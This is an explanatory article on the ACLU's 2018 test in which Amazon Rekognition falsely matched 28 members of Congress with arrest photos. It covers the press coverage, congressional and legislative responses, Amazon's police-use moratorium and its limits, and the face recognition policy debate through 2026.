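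Using a single threshold for everyone can produce unequal error rates when similarity scores differ between groups. NIST advises customers to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which is stricter than setting it for the average.

None of these results describes Rekognition. Wood wrote in 2019 that the service could not be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud, though he offered to work with NIST on another method. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST still does not test cloud services. NIST's regions of birth also only roughly correspond to American racial groups. The one-to-many test has no Latin American category, although half of the 12 members of color with false matches were Hispanic.

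### A later test of Rekognition

Knott and colleagues, mostly at the California Institute of Technology, tested Rekognition and four other cloud services. They compared photos one to one and paired different people only within the same demographic group, so the makeup of a gallery could not affect the results. One set of photos showed celebrities, ten from each of eight groups defined by race and sex. The other showed athletes from the Tokyo Olympics.

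Among the celebrities, Rekognition had a markedly higher error rate for Asian women. The pattern was different for the athletes' photos, and Knott and colleagues concluded that differences in the test photos probably accounted for much of the apparent bias. Their clearest finding about Rekognition was the higher error rate for Asian women, but the ACLU's test falsely matched none of the 11 Asian American or Pacific Islander women who were in Congress in July 2018.

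## What the press, Congress and Amazon did with the result

The test made national news within hours of its release on July 26, 2018, and five of the 28 lawmakers wrote to Amazon the same day. Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police for almost two more years.

### The first days of coverage

Most outlets put the number 28 in the headline and made clear that the matches were wrong. The New York Times ran Singer's story under the words "Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers", and The Guardian used the headline *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 28 lawmakers with mugshots, ACLU says*. Fortune's headline, *Amazon's Facial Recognition Linked the Faces of 28 Members of Congress*, left out that the matches were incorrect, though Reisinger (2018) explained this in the text.

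Other outlets did not distinguish between being arrested and being a criminal, though an arrest photo shows only that police arrested someone, not that a court convicted them. Techdirt's *Congress Members Want Answers After Amazon's Facial Recognition Software* joked at the end of its headline that the software "Says 28 Of Them Are Criminals". MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software* described the people in the gallery as "known criminals".

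The outlets also handled the threshold differently. Singer and BuzzFeed News both reported that the ACLU had used the default of 80, that Amazon recommended 95 to police, and that Amazon's website used 80 in an example with faces. Techdirt gave both numbers and the ACLU's reply. Reisinger reported Amazon's complaint about "confidence thresholds" without giving a figure, so Fortune's readers could not tell what Amazon thought the ACLU had done wrong. MIT Technology Review didn't mention the threshold and summed up Amazon's defense as advice to use the software to "narrow the field".

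None of these five stories mentioned that a higher threshold would also make the software miss more of the people police were looking for. Readers who learned about the threshold could easily have concluded that Amazon's fix had no drawback.

### Letters to Amazon

Five lawmakers, all of whom Rekognition had falsely matched, wrote to Jeff Bezos on July 26. Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis asked for an immediate meeting about the "defects" of the technology, according to USA Today's *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* (2018). Edward Markey, Luis Gutiérrez and Mark DeSaulnier asked how Amazon tested the software for accuracy and bias, and which government agencies used it. Markey also joined Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, two senators whom Rekognition had not matched, in a letter asking 39 federal law enforcement agencies how they used face recognition.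 *Hear no evil, see no evil*, a post on the ACLU of Massachusetts blog Privacy SOS, describes the letter.

The five who wrote to Bezos were Democrats, but some Republicans were worried too. Tom Garrett of Virginia, one of the 13 Republicans with a false match, told BuzzFeed News that the technology "isn't ready for prime time" and that its risks to liberty outweighed its benefits. Wyden said Rekognition had failed to clear "an absurdly low hurdle", but he asked for clear rules and tight controls on government use rather than the moratorium the ACLU wanted. Emanuel Cleaver, a Missouri Democrat whom the software had not matched, cited a 2012 study co-written by an FBI technologist, which found that algorithms used by several police forces performed 5 to 10 percent worse for African Americans than for white people.

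Amazon's answers did not satisfy the lawmakers. On November 29, 2018, Markey, Gutiérrez, Gomez and Lewis wrote to Bezos again, with four Democrats who had not been among the 28: Jan Schakowsky, Pramila Jayapal, Ro Khanna and Judy Chu. TechSpot's *Lawmakers still seeking details on Amazon's facial recognition software* quotes their complaint that Amazon had "failed to provide sufficient answers", particularly about whether it had assessed the software for bias. FedScoop reported that the complaint covered three of the seven questions in Markey's July letter.

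BuzzFeed News' *House Democrats Just Sent A Third Letter To Amazon* quotes the eight lawmakers as saying that face recognition "may one day serve as a useful tool" for police. Gomez told the outlet that he expected more support now that Democrats had won the House.

### Hearings and bills

Gomez spent the following months pressing the House Committee on Oversight and Reform to hold a hearing, and he told Quartz that he had met with Amazon nine times. The committee held the hearing on May 22, 2019. Gomez, DeSaulnier and Lacy Clay, all of whom Rekognition had falsely matched, attended as committee members.

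Both parties were hostile to the technology. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, said it was "time for a timeout", according to VentureBeat. Mark Meadows, another Republican, credited the Democratic chairman, Elijah Cummings, with finding "the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together".

The ACLU's test was only one cause of all this. The committee had already held a hearing on police face recognition in 2017, where witnesses said that it misidentified women and minorities more often. In the transcript of the 2019 hearing (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019), neither Cummings nor Jordan mentions the test in his opening statement. Cummings talked about Baltimore, where police had used face recognition to find and arrest protesters after the death of Freddie Gray in 2015. Jordan recalled an earlier hearing on Stingrays,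 devices that imitate cell towers to locate phones. Both worried about the government tracking people at political rallies, which has little to do with false matches.

People did use the test as an example. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentioned it when reporting on the testimony that day. A House committee had already filed Singer's story in the record of a March 2019 hearing, and Gomez submitted the ACLU's own report at another in January 2020, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020).

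On June 25, 2020, Markey introduced a bill with Jayapal, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Ayanna Pressley to ban federal agencies from using face recognition for surveillance. Vanian (2020), in *New bill would bar federal agencies from using facial-recognition technology*, linked its timing to that summer's debate over policing and racial justice. The sponsors tried again in March 2023, according to the Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023), and again on September 25, 2026.

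Mills (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that the latest version would bar federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and withhold some federal grants from states that do not pass matching bans. The grant condition matters because most American police work for state and local governments, which a ban on federal use would not affect. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that agencies could use such systems only with explicit authorization from Congress. Congress has not passed a moratorium in the more than eight years since the ACLU asked for one.

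### The ACLU repeats the test

The ACLU ran the same kind of test on the California legislature in August 2019. Rekognition falsely matched 26 of the 120 members (22 percent) with arrest photos. The legislature was then debating a bill to keep face recognition off police body cameras, and Phil Ting, the Assembly member who wrote it, was one of the 26. Amazon accused the ACLU of "misusing" the software by counting matches below the recommended threshold of 99 percent. The bill became law that October, but its three-year ban expired at the start of 2023.

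The rate in California was four times the rate in Congress, and chance can't explain the difference. At Congress's rate of 5.2 percent, the ACLU would have expected about six false matches among the 120 people in the California test. The photos, the gallery or the software must have differed in a way that made false matches more common. Comparitech's later searches at a threshold of 80 produced false matches for 5 to 6 percent of politicians, which suggests that the figure for Congress was more typical.

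In October 2019 the ACLU of Massachusetts, which was campaigning for a statewide moratorium on government use of face recognition, ran a similar test on professional athletes from New England teams. Rekognition falsely matched nearly one in six of the 188 athletes, including Duron Harmon of the New England Patriots. The athletes were famous enough to attract the same kind of coverage as members of Congress.

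These repeat tests produced more publicity than evidence. Amazon had objected to the 80 percent confidence threshold in 2018, and also running the searches at 99 percent would have shown whether the objection was valid.

### How Amazon came to stop police sales

Amazon had rejected any ban before the test. In June 2018, Amazon's Matt Wood wrote that nobody had reported police abuse of Rekognition and that it was "the wrong approach to impose a ban on promising new technologies". He said customers who broke the law or violated people's rights would lose access. But in July, Teresa Carlson, an Amazon vice president, told a security conference that the company had drawn no "red lines" around government sales and often did not know everything agencies did with its tools. Privacy SOS pointed out that Amazon could hardly enforce its rules against uses it did not know about.

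Amazon kept to this position through 2019. Some shareholders proposed that it stop selling Rekognition to governments, and others asked for a study of the effects on civil rights. Amazon asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to leave both proposals off the ballot, and the commission refused. At the annual meeting, on the same day as the Oversight Committee's hearing, the proposal to stop sales won 2.4 percent of the vote and the one for a study won 27.5 percent. Andy Jassy, the head of AWS, was still defending police use in February 2020, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

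On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. It said it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules.

Reporters explained the change in different ways. CRN credited the Black Lives Matter protests. SiliconANGLE (2020) noted that Amazon had given no specific reason and inferred that it was the death of George Floyd, a Black man whom Minneapolis police had killed on May 25. Fortune (2020) described a longer campaign by civil rights groups and investors that included the ACLU's test, and noted that IBM had left the face recognition business two days earlier. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU said that it "took two years for Amazon to get to this point".

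The timing suggests that the protests influenced Amazon more than the test did. Amazon resisted for more than 22 months after the test, then pulled back from police face recognition 16 days after Floyd's death. IBM and Microsoft also pulled back that June, although the ACLU had not tested their software on members of Congress. The test's contribution is harder to measure. It probably helped make face recognition one of the policing issues that companies felt they had to address that summer, and helped make Amazon the company most people associated with it.

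In a June 16 letter to Bezos, Gomez (2020) complained that Amazon's 102-word announcement did not specify whether sales would stop, whether existing contracts would continue, or whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). He attached 11 requests that he said Amazon had ignored or answered badly, the oldest dating from the day of the ACLU's test. One was for an explanation of why Amazon still sold police a product they could run at the default threshold of 80.

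Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely on May 18, 2021. The Associated Press reported that the company did not explain why. The ACLU (2021) welcomed the decision. AI Business (2021) noted that Amazon still had not clarified whether the moratorium applied to ICE or the FBI.

### What the moratorium covers

Amazon's moratorium is narrower than its June 2020 announcement suggested. The company announced a halt to "police use" of its face recognition technology, with exceptions for organizations that help trafficking victims and missing children. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports, based on archived copies of Amazon's terms of service, that the moratorium covered only criminal investigations when it first appeared in the terms on June 26, 2020.

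The terms that AWS updated in May 2026 still have this limit. They apply the moratorium to "police departments" that use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and exempt searches for missing persons. A separate set of rules covers any "Law Enforcement Agency", which AWS defines as a government body whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. These agencies may use face comparison in criminal investigations if they meet several conditions:

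- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency takes any action that could affect someone's civil liberties.
- The agency must train its staff and tell the public how it uses face recognition.
- It must go through an independent review, such as applying for a warrant, before using Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a particular person, except in emergencies.

The conditions set no match threshold, so Amazon's 99 percent figure remains a recommendation. The terms also do not define "police department". A police department would seem to be a law enforcement agency, so separate rules for the two make sense only if the moratorium leaves some agencies out.

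| Use of Rekognition | Does the moratorium apply? |
|---|---|
| A city police department compares faces to identify a robbery suspect | Yes |
| The same department looks for a missing child | No |
| A federal agency compares faces in a criminal investigation | Unclear |
| Any agency searches seized photos for weapons | No |
| A foreign military compares faces outside a criminal investigation | No |

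The FBI is the most important unclear case. In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the bureau was starting a project called Tyr, which would use Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images. Searching for nudity, weapons, and explosives is outside the moratorium because it does not involve comparing faces. "Other identifying information" could include faces, and neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would tell FedScoop whether it did.

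Amazon replied that it was "false" to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium, and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating it. That may well be correct, but Amazon could say the same even if the FBI were comparing faces, as long as it did not count the bureau as a police department. Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California said that providing Rekognition to the Justice Department would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had broken its promise.

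Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a British employment case that UK police had run Rekognition on millions of mugshots in a national database. Amazon denied breaching the moratorium, and Biometric Update had not verified his documents when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

### The debate in 2026

Supporters of police use point mainly to crimes that are hard to solve otherwise. Amazon cites human trafficking, child exploitation and missing children. Singer noted in a story on the ACLU's test that police had recently used face recognition to identify the man charged with the shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland. Orlando's police chief, John Mina, defended his department's trial of Rekognition, saying it was "to prevent the next tragedy". Supporters argue that a match is only a lead, which officers check before acting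 on it, so a ban would give up real benefits to prevent errors that good procedure can catch.

Supporters of a ban reply that police do not follow the procedure. Guariglia (2025) makes this argument in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He cites a Washington Post investigation as evidence that officers routinely arrest the person the software ranks highest without investigating for themselves. Mills reports that the ACLU filed two lawsuits over wrongful arrests in 2026, in Maryland and Florida. Guariglia also argues that the technology is too dangerous for police even if it is fully accurate, an objection that more checking would not answer.

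Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether police will obey limits. Indiana tried to make one limit binding with a 2026 law that requires other evidence before a lineup. Defense lawyers can enforce a legal requirement like this, which they could never do with Amazon's recommendations.

Federal policy is moving toward wider use of face recognition. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to give local police the face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. Amazon's moratorium can't prevent this because it restricts only Amazon's own customers.

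Markey has made immigration enforcement his main target. In September 2025 he, Wyden and Merkley urged ICE to stop using the phone app Mobile Fortify (Office of Edward J. Markey, *Markey, Wyden, and Merkley Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App*, 2025). In February 2026 the three senators and Jayapal introduced a bill to ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using face recognition. It would also make the agencies delete the data they had collected and let individuals sue (Office of Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) endorsed the bill, objecting that ICE does not let people opt out of scans and keeps the data for 15 years.

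Rekognition was in the news again in November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarizes a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. The Israeli military reportedly uploaded the photos early in the Gaza war and used Rekognition to look for hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. The military declined to discuss its contracts, and AWS said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud.

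According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, the documents do not establish what threshold the military used or whether people reviewed the matches. The threshold would matter a great deal with a gallery that large. The ACLU found about two false matches per million comparisons at the default threshold of 80. At that rate, a single search of 3.5 million photos would return about seven wrong people.
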